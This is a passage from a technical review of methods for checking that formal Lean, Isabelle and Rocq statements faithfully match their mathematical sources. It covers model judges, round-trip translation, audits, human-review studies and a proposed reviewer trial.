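| Round trip | 87.4% | 88.4% | 80 | 77 |

The round trip more than halved the false alarms but nearly tripled the number of missed defects. Suppose the same rates held for 1,000 statements of which 140 were unfaithful, the proportion that Google DeepMind found in its own collection. The informed judge would flag 134 of the 140, along with 254 faithful statements. The round trip would flag 124, along with 108 faithful ones. A reviewer who rechecked every flagged statement would have 156 fewer to read with the round trip, but would miss 10 more unfaithful ones. That may be worthwhile for a training set, but not for a small collection of important theorems.

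We learn less about defects from the Isabelle and Rocq results. Defect recall fell by at most 3.3 points there, but 92% of the unfaithful Isabelle statements and 83% of the Rocq ones are plain negations of the originals, which the team considers the easiest defect to catch.

False alarms matter more as translators improve, because fewer of the rejected statements are wrong. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 judged Lean translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A later review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected. For most of the weaker systems in the study, at least 78% of the rejections were correct. The reviewers were also models, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was partly reviewing its own translations. Even so, when the judge is weaker than the translator, most of its rejections may be false alarms.

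### Where the gain comes from

Amster and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. When the first model could see the source while writing the English, macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points across the four languages studied. But defect recall fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the share of faithful statements accepted stayed level or rose. This pattern is what one would expect if the model silently repaired defects in the formal statement as it translated.

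Letting the *judge* see the formal statement had the opposite effect. Its acceptance rate for faithful statements fell by 10 to 12 points in the three proof assistants. On Lean, the published scores imply that its detection rate for defects also rose by roughly 4 to 6 points. This version has lower macro recall, but a reviewer who cares mainly about missed errors may prefer it.

When the team removed the English translation and had the judge compare the source directly with the formal statement, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, the score fell by a further 2.8 to 6.0 points. The translation itself therefore helped Sonnet, beyond the advice in the prompt. The first model is also instructed to ignore meaningless structure, such as double negations, which could have made the controls too easy. When the team tested this by removing some of the rewrites from the lists, the score changed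 by at most 0.8 points.

The choice of judge mattered more than any of these changes. The next table gives macro recall on Lean for four judges. The last column reports the version in which the judge also sees the formal statement, because the team did not run the better version with other judges.

| Judge | Direct | Informed direct | Round trip, judge also sees the formal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
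| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |

The round trip made DeepSeek a useful judge, whereas before it was little better than guessing. It made almost no difference to Gemini, whose round-trip score was within a point of its score as an informed direct judge in all three proof assistants. A single call to Gemini with no advice also outscored the best round trip with Sonnet in all three. Anyone with access to a stronger model would gain more by using it as the judge than by adding a translation step. The version in which the judge sees only English might still help Gemini a little, but nobody has published that test.

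### An experiment in which the round trip lost

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, reached the opposite result. They used Lean translations, written by models, of problems from China's college entrance examination, and compared each method's verdicts with human labels. DeepSeek-V3 played every role. The direct judge had an F1 score of 0.85 and the round trip 0.65. (F1 combines precision and recall into one figure.)

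The paper does not clearly say which verdict is positive. Its discussion of false positives makes sense only if "faithful" is the positive verdict, so precision is the share of accepted statements that are faithful, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the method accepts. The last column below is derived from precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unfaithful statements accepted for every 100 faithful ones in the sample |
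|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 | 37 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 | 4 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 | 6 |

The round trip had a lower F1 score than the direct judge because it rejected half of the faithful statements. But it accepted only about a tenth as many unfaithful ones, so it was a much better filter against errors. F1 obscures this because it leaves out correct rejections. LeanScorer, the team's own method, did best overall. It splits the source into premises and conclusions and rates how well the Lean statement captures each one.

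The two experiments therefore disagree about more than which method wins. The round trip was the more lenient method in the *claimcheck* study, at least on Lean, and the stricter one in *Mathesis*. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **The model.** DeepSeek-V3 is much older than the models that Amster's team used. If it leaves a condition out of its English version, the comparison will reject a faithful statement.
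- **The prompt.** Amster's team gave the judge a list of harmless rewrites. They also replaced an earlier instruction to be strict and to prefer flagging a mismatch. A change of wording like this can exchange false alarms for missed defects without making the judge any better at reading.
- **The labels.** People labelled the statements in *Mathesis*. Amster's labels mostly follow from how the team made each statement, and changing a number will occasionally leave the meaning the same.
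- **The errors.** The mistakes in *Mathesis* are ones that a model made while trying to translate correctly. Amster's team planted theirs by rule.

The last difference, that Amster's errors were planted, may be the most important. *FormalRx* tested direct judges on ConsistencyCheck, whose errors occurred naturally in miniF2F and ProofNet, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 49% of them. The same model, as the informed judge in Amster's experiment, caught 95.9% of the planted Lean errors. The prompts differed, and some of the ConsistencyCheck labels are open to dispute, but a gap of 47 points suggests that planted errors are far easier to find. The round trip would probably also catch less than 88.4% of real mistakes.

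*FormalRx* also shows how much direct judges differ in strictness. GPT-5.2 caught 87% of the same errors, but only 55% of the errors it flagged were real, compared with 92% for Sonnet.

A check used in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* was also too strict. It comes from the developers of Herald, a model that translates mathematics into Lean. In this version, a small model, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, translates the Lean back into English, and DeepSeek-V3 compares the result with the source. The researchers applied the check to Lean translations of the original miniF2F test problems and had Lean experts grade the same translations.

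| Translator and number of attempts | Passed the round trip | Faithful according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina, 1 attempt | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Herald, 1 attempt | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina, 128 attempts | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald, 128 attempts | 97.5% | 62.7% |

With one attempt per problem, the check passed only 58.6% of all Kimina's translations, so it must have rejected at least a third of the faithful ones. This fits the result in *Mathesis*.

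With 128 attempts, the check looks far too lenient. The paper suggests that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it has more translations to judge. A simpler explanation is that the check had 128 chances to pass a translation, while the experts graded only the first attempt that compiled. If the check had an independent 2% chance of accepting each bad translation, it would pass at least one of 128 bad translations 92% of the time. The two columns therefore measure different things in the last two rows. The leniency is still a danger in practice, because anyone who generates many translations and keeps one that passes is also selecting for the check's mistakes.

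### Comparing piece by piece

The semantic audit in *FYAN*, by Zhao and colleagues, compares the source with the Lean statement piece by piece, without translating anything back into English. A model first breaks the source into a tree of objects, hypotheses and claims, each tied to a quotation, before it sees any Lean. A program extracts a tree of the same kind from Lean's parsed version of the formal statement. The model then pairs the pieces of the two trees and records how each pair is related, and fixed rules turn this record into a verdict. If the source assumes *x* > 0 and *x* < 1 but the Lean statement assumes only *x* > 0, the second condition remains unpaired and the program reports an omission.

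One miniF2F problem shows why it helps to use Lean's own parse. In it, the first five terms of an arithmetic series add up to 70 and the first ten to 210. In one Lean version, the first condition is `∑ k in range 5, a + k * d = 70`. Lean ends the sum after `a`, so the condition becomes 5*a* + *kd* = 70, with *k* as a separate variable. A direct judge accepted the statement, but the audit rejected it and identified the faulty hypothesis. As with the misplaced bracket in Erdős Problem 1054, a round trip would catch this error only if the translator followed Lean's parsing.

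Zhao and colleagues compared their audit with a direct judge on 300 statements from ConsistencyCheck, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for both. They scored both methods against the original labels and their stricter relabelling, described earlier.

| Labels | Method | Defect recall | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Direct judge | 82.0% | 27 | 8 |
| Original | Audit | 87.3% | 19 | 39 |
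| Stricter | Direct judge | 63.6% | 75 | 0 |
| Stricter | Audit | 77.7% | 46 | 10 |

By the original labels, the audit caught 8 more errors than the direct judge but raised 31 more false alarms. The small lead in errors caught depends on how the team scored 10 cases in which the audit produced no valid record. They counted these as rejections. Counting them as acceptances would reduce the audit's recall to 82.7%, almost the same as the direct judge's.

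The audit's advantage is clearer under the stricter labels, though these use the same criterion as the audit. The direct judge's prompt also contained that criterion, with an instruction to allow "nothing missing, added, weakened or strengthened", yet the judge accepted 48 of the 56 statements that the relabelling had changed to "inconsistent". Telling a model to be strict evidently achieves less than making it account for every piece of the statement. The audit costs about 20 times as much per statement as the direct judge.

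Together with the result for LeanScorer, the experiment suggests that a clause-by-clause comparison is worth adding to round trips, where the judge usually gives one verdict on the whole text. The experiment did not include a round trip, so it is not evidence for round trips themselves.

### Whether the English can hide an error

*FormalRx* makes a more basic objection, that translating a formal statement back into English can hide an error and make a wrong statement appear to match its source. It adds that such methods often have low recall. The paper gives no measurements to support this and doesn't test any round-trip methods.

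The *claimcheck* experiment supports part of the objection, since the English hid more errors when the translator could see the source. But even with a blind translator, the round trip on Lean had a detection rate 7.5 points lower than the informed direct judge's. Some of the missed errors may have disappeared in the translation, and the judge reading the English may have overlooked others that were still visible there. The published results do not separate the two.

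Hiding the source from the translator also does not help when a familiar word has a different meaning in Lean. An exercise in Herstein's algebra textbook is to show that an ideal of the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices is either zero or the whole ring. In the textbook, "ideal" means a two-sided ideal, which is closed under multiplication by any matrix on either side. In Mathlib, `Ideal` means a *left* ideal, which only has to be closed under multiplication on the left. The matrices whose second column is zero form a left ideal that is neither zero nor the whole ring, so the Lean statement is false. A translator who has never seen the exercise would still naturally write "ideal", and the English would match the source.

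Showing the judge the formal statement might not solve this either. In Zhao's audit, the record for this exercise contained evidence from Mathlib that `Ideal` means a left ideal, yet the model accepted the statement. The English version has to include the definition, and the judge has to check that definition against the meaning in the source.

### Using both methods

A round trip and a direct judge make different mistakes, so one can catch errors that the other misses. Meek and colleagues ran both on 95 entries from their formalized textbook. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the direct judge and also wrote the blind translations, which gpt-oss-120b, a model from another family, compared with the book. The direct judge classified 40 entries as different and the round trip 38. They had 26 of these entries in common, while the direct judge alone flagged another 14 and the round trip alone another 12. The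 researchers did not report which method was right on the 26 entries where the verdicts differed. On two larger formalizations by other teams, the methods agreed on 75% and 78% of the entries.

Mei and Douglas accept a statement only if it passes both the direct judge and the round trip. GPT-5.5 is the direct judge. For the round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the English and GPT-5.5 compares it with the source. Mei and Douglas tested this on ProofNet, using the labels from *Ground False*, and on the problems from *Beyond Compilation*. Their totals vary by a few statements between analyses, so the figures below are approximate.

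| Problems | Method | Labelled errors caught | Statements flagged despite a "correct" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | GPT-5.5 alone | 178 of 204 | 13 of 163 |
| ProofNet | With the round trip | 183 of 204 | 20 of 163 |
| *Beyond Compilation* | GPT-5.5 alone | 96 of 106 | 28 of 245 |
| *Beyond Compilation* | With the round trip | 101 of 106 | 50 of 245 |

Adding the round trip caught about five more errors in each collection. This gain is small, as the results for Gemini in the *claimcheck* study would suggest, but the errors occurred naturally and a strong direct judge had missed them. Some of the extra alarms were also justified. Experts reviewed the 50 flagged *Beyond Compilation* statements that had "correct" labels and found real defects in about half, including 12 in which the source itself was wrong.

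## Whether English versions help human reviewers

Reviewers can always check a formal statement by reading the code beside the source statement. An English version is worth adding only if it helps them find more real misformalizations or find them faster. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of this.

Developers have built tools for human review. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of economics papers that AI agents formalized in Lean. Its review page shows the paper's theorem beside the Lean version and a blind translation of the Lean back into English. Garg reports that people have used the page only sparsely, and says it is an open question how humans will finish the checking. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows a Lean statement beside its source and lets the reviewer run tests on it. The tests were evaluated on 1,527 labelled statements,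 but no human reviewers took part.

The closest evidence comes from people who read the code without an English version, students who read the English without the code, and volunteers who judged logical formulas in several formats.

### Reviewers with the source and the code

Google DeepMind maintains a Lean 4 version of miniF2F, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Its developers added English comments beside the Lean statements to make misformalizations easier to identify. The comments give their best guess at each problem's original wording, which they took from an online archive of contest problems and a dataset of competition mathematics. Because the comments are not translations of the Lean, a reviewer can compare the code with them but cannot rely on them to explain what the code means. DeepMind's version has many fewer misformalizations than the original, but its description does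 not include any measurement of how much the comments helped people find them.

*Beyond Compilation* describes in much more detail how people compared sources with code. Four reviewers with graduate training in mathematics or computer science, two of whom co-wrote the study, read university-level statements and AI systems' Lean translations of them. They scored each translation from 0 to 10, and a 9 or 10 counted as faithful. The study mentions no English version of the code.

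In one audit, three of the reviewers scored 67 translations that compiled but had been rejected by a pair of model judges. The majority confirmed 54 as translation errors and considered the other 13 faithful. Individual counts varied, with one reviewer confirming 45 of the 67, another 49, and the third 54 of the 62 they scored.

The same three people also scored 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. Their majority verdict matched the model judges' on 54 of them. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations, but one reviewer classed 22 of 58 as unfaithful and another only 8 of 59. Agreement was worse on 69 translations that one of the judges had rejected, where pairs of reviewers agreed on 70% to 75%. Their kappa scores on these, which are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.12 to 0.27.

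In one disagreement, the three reviewers gave scores of 10, 5 and 2 to a Lean translation of the claim that a non-empty set of real matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean hypotheses without containing the identity. A literal informalization, with "or 0 if the matrix has no inverse", might have alerted the reviewer who gave the translation 10, while a fluent one would have reassured all three reviewers by repeating "closed under inverses".

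Checks in Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One omitted the hypothesis *a* ≤ *b*, without which the theorem is false. An English version would probably have helped there, because a reviewer comparing it with the source clause by clause would notice the missing condition. Another translation assumes `HasSum b t`, which for real numbers requires absolute convergence, an assumption the source does not make. Most translators would put this into English as "the series has sum *t*", so the English version would have matched the source despite the error.

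Other teams' reviewers miss errors too. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that people had already formalized and reviewed. Reviewers need more help, but none of this evidence shows whether an English version would provide it.

### Students who read the English

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studied readers who could not write Lean proofs. The LeanSide system is for students working on a proof. It translates each step into Lean and tries to verify it. Another component then translates the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics, without seeing what the student wrote.

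The researchers analysed two-hour sessions with 23 students from a university linear algebra course. The students wrote proofs, read the system's English version of each step and said whether it was what they had meant. Researchers who knew the course compared the same steps with the generated Lean code. The students agreed with these researchers on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones.

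Those are good results for people who don't know Lean, but the experts found only 40 unfaithful steps among about 1,155. If the two rates applied to all the steps, the students would have caught 33 of the 40 and objected to about 145 faithful ones, so fewer than one in five of their objections would have been right. A mistaken objection does a student little harm, but in a large library each one would take up a Lean expert's time.

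The English versions exposed real differences between what students wrote and what the system formalized. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and multiply matrices whose dimensions do not match. Lean would not accept such a product, so the system sometimes silently corrected it. In 11 revisions, students found a mistake of their own because the English version differed from what they had written.

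Students also overlooked some differences. LeanSide puts a green mark beside each verified step, and students usually turned first to the steps with error messages. The researchers describe three cases in which a student missed an unfaithful translation, usually because Lean had proved it and the step was green. All three led to unproductive revisions. The system prompts students to confirm every translation before submitting their work, but most did so only at the end, after dealing with all the error messages.

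After the proof session, the researchers gave the students a five-minute introduction to Lean's syntax and had them read the code for one of their steps. Twenty of the 23 said the code added nothing they needed. The other three found the English comments in the code useful. One learned from a comment that a verified step was true only because both sides were 0.

The study shows that people who don't know Lean can compare an informalization with its source fairly well. It had no group that worked from code alone, so it cannot show that English is better than code. The students also had an advantage over most reviewers because they had just written the source themselves and knew what they meant.

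### Formulas with and without English

The closest study to a direct comparison comes from robotics. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at particular times. Each of 62 participants judged 30 cases from a grid version of capture the flag. In each case, they saw a starting position and a specification of the blue team's moves, and decided whether every plan that met the specification would win. The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

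Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time on average. The format made no significant difference to their accuracy, although they tended to prefer the text. This result does not rule out a modest benefit, but it suggests that readers' preference for English is not reliable evidence that it helps them.

Participants did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people stopped looking once they found a single winning plan. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

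This experiment differs from a review of theorem statements because participants had to work out the consequences of a specification, whereas a reviewer compares two statements. The English text also only replaced symbols with words, which removed the difficulty of the notation but not of the logic. A literal informalization of Lean adds information, such as the fact that 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so it could help where a plain transcription would not.

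Readers who already know the notation may need less help. Siu and colleagues summarize a study by Greenman and colleagues of linear temporal logic, a related language. The participants, students and researchers who knew the language, made many mistakes translating English into formulas but tended to do well translating formulas into English. Lean experts may likewise be able to produce their own English version as they read, though Lean's library definitions make that harder.

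### What a reviewer gains and loses

The main argument for English versions is that they let experts in the subject check the statement. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system built on this idea. Its agent asks a paper's author, in ordinary mathematical language, whenever it is unsure what a statement means, and the author decides on any repair that would weaken a main result.

Garg, who has not written a line of the library's Lean, gives an example of the problem that such authors face. One definition is supposed to describe Thompson sampling, a method of choosing between options whose values are uncertain. Garg could not tell from the code whether it was right. In English, it comes to this:

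> A fixed rule picks a best option for every list of values. The policy chooses each option with the probability that the rule picks it for a list of values drawn at random from the current beliefs.

An economist can check that. They might notice that the rule always resolves the same tie in the same way, which excludes a policy that tosses a coin between two equally good options. But they would not notice a second restriction, because the English above just says "beliefs". The code gives these beliefs the type `PMF`, which in Mathlib covers only distributions concentrated on a countable set of values and so excludes normal distributions.

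English can also make a missing condition stand out. The English translation of Codex's version of Brouwer's theorem describes *f* only as a continuous function on *S*. A mathematician who knows the theorem is likely to ask where *f* takes its values. The omission is harder to see in a list of Isabelle assumptions, at least for someone who seldom reads them.

The same fluency is also an argument against English versions. A reviewer who reads a familiar theorem in good English has little reason to doubt it, and the bias towards approval in the temporal-logic experiment suggests that people need a reason before they doubt a statement. But that experiment is weak evidence against English in particular, since its participants saw formulas and trees as well.

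A reviewer who relies on the English also inherits its mistakes, such as the false sentences Hickey found in a coding agent's explanations of its own Lean. Jana and colleagues argue that informalizations fail "mostly by omission or paraphrase drift", and that a judge can catch this by comparing the English with the Lean. That helps only readers who can make the comparison.

Lean experts may also read the code less carefully if the English looks right. Nobody has measured this, but LeanSide's green marks had a similar effect on students, who gave less attention to steps that appeared to be finished.

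Whether an English version helps depends on whether the reviewer can read Lean. An economist who cannot read Lean has no better way to check the statement, so even an imperfect English version is useful. A Lean expert can read the code directly, and the English could make their review better or worse.

### A trial that would settle it

A trial should use real misformalizations that someone has since corrected. *Formal Conjectures* could supply them, because its maintainers had merged 511 such fixes by October 2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Each fix provides a faulty and a repaired version of the same statement, and each reviewer would see only one of the two. Experts would need to check the repaired versions first, because repairs can be incomplete. The four sets of changes to Erdős Problem 128 are an example. The trial should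 leave out errors in the source itself.

All reviewers would see the source statement, together with one of the following:

| Arm | What else the reviewer sees | Lean experts | Subject experts without Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | The Lean statement and the definitions it uses | Yes | No |
| English only | A blind informalization | Yes | Yes |
| Both | The Lean, the definitions and the informalization | Yes | Yes |

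One study could compare Lean experts who have only the code with Lean experts who also have an English translation, which would show whether the English helps people who can already read Lean. Another could compare subject experts who have only the English with Lean experts who have only the code, which would show whether a mathematician can check formalized statements without learning Lean.

The amount of code shown to reviewers also matters. *MechAlign* (2026) compares reviewing a theorem alone, with its whole project, and with only the definitions it depends on. The last option suits this trial best, because reviewers cannot find an error in a definition they cannot see, and a whole project would take too long to read.

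The trial arm with both could use the layout from *CausalSmith* (2026), which puts a paper's statement next to the Lean version and separates the hypotheses from the conclusions. *CausalSmith* also labels any Lean hypothesis that is not in the paper's statement. The trial would have to leave out those labels because they would reveal some of the errors.

Earlier studies suggest several other rules:

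- **Define "faithful" in advance.** In *Beyond Compilation*, the source claims that a certain map is an injective homomorphism. The Lean conclusion says only that the map is injective, because its type already makes it a homomorphism. Two reviewers out of three rejected this, and the disagreement had nothing to do with how well they read the code.
- **Ask reviewers to identify the error.** Otherwise a reviewer who rejects a faulty statement for a mistaken reason gets credit for finding the fault.
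- **Hide whether Lean has a proof.** LeanSide's green marks show how this can distract people.
- **Forbid AI tools.** Two of the reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* reported using language models a little.

The main measurements would be the share of wrongly formalized statements that reviewers catch, the share of faithful statements they reject, and the time they spend on each statement. Measuring false rejections is essential because a format that merely makes reviewers more suspicious would also lead them to catch more errors.

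To work out the size of the trial, suppose that reviewers catch 60% of the unfaithful statements with code only and 75% with an English version as well. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured either. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

independent judgments of unfaithful statements. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Testing each of the two English arms against code only, with a standard correction for making two comparisons, raises the number to about 181. A smaller improvement is much harder to detect: a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 353 judgments per arm, even with a single comparison.

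Judgments by the same reviewer are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Seven people each formalized six problems, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points. Apart from that effect, the chance of success varied with a standard deviation of 20 points between people and 28 points between problems.

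A standard deviation of 0.20 is a variance of 0.04, and the variance of a yes-or-no result is at most 0.25. Differences between people therefore accounted for at least 16% of the variance. If reviewers differ to the same extent and each judges *m* unfaithful statements, the trial needs 1 + 0.16(*m* − 1) times as many judgments:

| Unfaithful statements per reviewer | Reviewers per arm | Judgments of unfaithful statements per arm |
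|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 149 |
| 5 | 49 | 245 |
| 10 | 37 | 370 |
| 20 | 31 | 620 |

Giving each reviewer more statements soon stops helping. Even with unlimited statements per reviewer, an arm would need about 24 reviewers. These figures are only a rough guide, because formalizing a theorem is a different task from reviewing one, and seven people are too few to measure individual differences well.

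Each reviewer also needs to judge faithful statements as well as unfaithful ones. The PutnamBench team needed about ten minutes to check a formalization, so at that rate ten of each kind would take each reviewer over three hours. Three study arms of 37 reviewers each would require 111 Lean experts, which may be more than anyone can recruit.

A more practical design would have each Lean expert work in all three arms, with different statements in each. Collins and colleagues did this to compare work with and without AI tools. Differences between people would then largely cancel out. Every statement should appear equally often in each arm, since problems varied even more than people did. The order of the arms should also vary, because a reviewer who has just read several English warnings about subtraction may start looking for subtraction problems in the code.

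An even mix of faulty and faithful statements is efficient, but it contains far more errors than a collection such as Google DeepMind's. Reviewers who realize that half the statements are wrong will probably become more suspicious than usual, so the organizers should not tell them the proportion. The organizers should also recalculate the number of false alarms for a collection with fewer errors, as with the LeanSide figures above.

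Finally, the organizers should check whether each error is still visible in the English version. If reviewers mostly miss errors that the translation hid, the translator needs better instructions. If they miss errors that are plain in the English, a better translation will not help, and reviewers may need a stricter procedure for comparing the two texts.

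## Checks that find what reading misses

A reviewer can compare an accurate English version with the source clause by clause and still accept a wrong statement. Two clauses may each look right but contradict each other. The English and the source may both omit an extreme case such as zero, or a library definition may differ from the mathematical idea it is named after. Finding these errors requires a calculation or a proof.

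### Statements that read correctly

The CombiBench error about the smallest period combines all three problems. The source, from the 2011 IMO shortlist, concerns an infinite periodic word *W* in the letters *a* and *b*, whose smallest period *N* is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive integer *n*. A finite word *U* is "ubiquitous" if *Ua*, *Ub*, *aU* and *bU* all appear in *W*, and the task is to prove that at least *n* non-empty words are ubiquitous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print the faulty version, which has these hypotheses:

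```
(W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ)
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

A natural translation is:

> *W* is an infinite word in two letters, *N* is greater than 2ⁿ, *W* has period *N*, and no smaller number is a period of *W*.

That is what "smallest period" means, so a reviewer would accept it. But *n* is at least 1, so *N* is at least 3. Since 0 is smaller than *N*, the last hypothesis implies that 0 is not a period of *W*. In Mathlib, 0 is a period of every word, as described earlier, so the hypotheses contradict each other.

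A more literal translation would say "no natural number below *N*, including 0, is a period". This gives the reviewer a better chance of catching the error, but they still have to ask whether Mathlib counts 0 as a period.

A FormalMATH problem fails in a similar way. The source assumes that, for every positive integer *n*, the sum of *a*_d over the divisors *d* of *n* is 2ⁿ. The Lean version assumes this for every natural number, including 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at *n* = 0 the sum is 0 instead of 2⁰ = 1, and no sequence satisfies the hypothesis.

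Contradictions between clauses are hard to see when comparing statements clause by clause. One source takes increasing numbers *a*₁ < ⋯ < *a*ₙ and sets *a*ₙ₊₁ = *a*₁ so that the indices in a formula wrap around. The Lean version requires all *n* + 1 terms to increase and the last to equal the first, which is impossible for *n* ≥ 1. Mei and Douglas had a similar case in their formalization of a reference work on special functions. A model judged the English version of one statement faithful, but the statement's hypotheses about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals contradicted each other.

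Sometimes the same extreme case is easy to miss in both the source and the English translation. Another CombiBench problem is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in a plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. "997 points" is a fair translation of the first Lean version, but that version allowed the points to coincide. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the statement is false.

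Library conventions can be just as hard to notice. In a calculus textbook, the integral of sin(*x*)/*x* from 0 to infinity is π/2, the limit of integrals over longer and longer intervals. Mathlib's integral returns 0 unless the function's absolute value also has a finite integral, and the absolute value of sin(*x*)/*x* does not. A formal statement that this integral equals π/2 is therefore false, even though its English translation matches the textbook. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) tells model judges to check for this.

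### Looking for a contradiction, or for an example

The easiest test for a vacuous statement is to try to derive `False` from its hypotheses in Lean. The static checkers described earlier do this with standard tactics. They find simple conflicts, such as *x* < 0 together with *x* > 0, but miss any contradiction that takes a substantial argument to derive.

Once a statement has been proved, Mei and Douglas use a different test: they replace the conclusion with a meaningless proposition and check whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, so the hypotheses must be contradictory. The test takes almost no effort, but it can miss a contradiction if the proof manipulates the original conclusion before deriving the contradiction.

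Neither test can show that the hypotheses are consistent, but one example that satisfies them all can. For the contest problem at the start, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1/2 is enough. In advanced mathematics, an example may take a lot of work. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a Lean formalization of a result in geometry. It names vacuity, where the definitions might describe no geometric object at all, as the most important failure that successful compilation cannot exclude. Formalizing known examples, called Wolf spaces, would rule that out, but the researchers have not done so and call their evidence against vacuity indirect.

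### Searching for counterexamples

Isabelle has two well-known tools that look for counterexamples. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, Nitpick translates the statement into a simpler logic and uses a SAT solver, a program for solving large logical puzzles, to look for a finite structure in which the statement fails. Quickcheck tries random values. Such tools are harder to build for Lean because its types are more complicated, though the Chako project connects Lean to a similar program.

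Testing small values is often enough to expose a wrong statement. For example, the Isabelle problem about the inverse of 6 fails at *m* = 11 and *x* = 2. But a finite search is of little use for Codex's version of Brouwer's theorem, because the counterexample is a continuous function on an interval.

A vacuous statement has no counterexamples, so an ordinary search finds nothing wrong with it. Replacing the conclusion with `False` and searching again can show that a statement is not vacuous, because any counterexample to the new statement is a case in which all the hypotheses hold. If the search finds nothing, the hypotheses may still be consistent, since the only examples may be infinite or too large for the search to reach.

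Mei and Douglas check formulas about special functions by computing both sides numerically at sample points. A program translates the Lean statement into calls to a Python library, matching each Lean definition to one Python function. This check catches wrong signs and constants, but it cannot handle definitions, limits or infinite sums. It can also miss a formula that fails only at isolated points, and it cannot detect that the Lean version covers a smaller domain than the source.

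Mei and Douglas compared GPT-5.5 as a direct judge with a combination of that judge, the round trip, and the numerical and vacuity checks:

| Problems | Labelled errors missed by the direct judge, then by the combination | Flags on statements labelled "correct", in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 26, then 14 | About 13, then 24 |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 10, then 3 | About 28, then 94 |

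Some of the improvement comes from the round trip, as described earlier. The trade-off in the second row is better than it looks because many of the "correct" labels were wrong. Experts who reviewed the flags found 61 defects among the *Beyond Compilation* statements labeled "correct".

### Testing the definitions

A test lemma is a small theorem with a known answer that a definition should satisfy. In the problem about the 997 points, for example, two different points should give exactly one red point, their midpoint. The first Lean definition also paired each point with itself, and the midpoint of a point and itself is that point, so the definition gives three red points and the test lemma is false. Requiring the given points to be different would not have fixed this, so the corrected version also excludes pairing a point with itself.

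Tests should include objects that the definition must reject. The definition of a polynomial with only odd coefficients, described earlier, had a first version that no polynomial satisfied. Testing it on *x* + 1 would have caught the error. The alternative repair, which required only the non-zero coefficients to be odd, passes that test. It wrongly accepts *x*² + 1, an error that only a test for rejection would catch.

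In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) had a model formalize 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Before their proving agent could attempt a question, it had to prove test lemmas showing that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. The agent then proved 44 conjectures that people confirmed were correctly formalized and previously unproved.

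Lean can often prove such lemmas by calculation, so most of the effort goes into thinking of good ones. They do not help if the definitions are right but the theorem uses them wrongly, for example with a quantifier in the wrong place. A wrong definition can also agree with the intended one on every tested case and differ on others.

### Trying to prove the statement and its negation

An automated prover can attack both a formal statement and its negation. What a result means depends on what people already know about the source:

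| Result | The source is a known theorem | The source is an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Expected, though a very short one may mean that the statement is vacuous or too weak | Either a discovery or a statement that is easier than intended |
| Disproof | The formal statement or the source is wrong | Either a discovery or a mistake in the formal statement |
| Neither | Weak evidence of an error, stronger if a good prover fails repeatedly | Expected |

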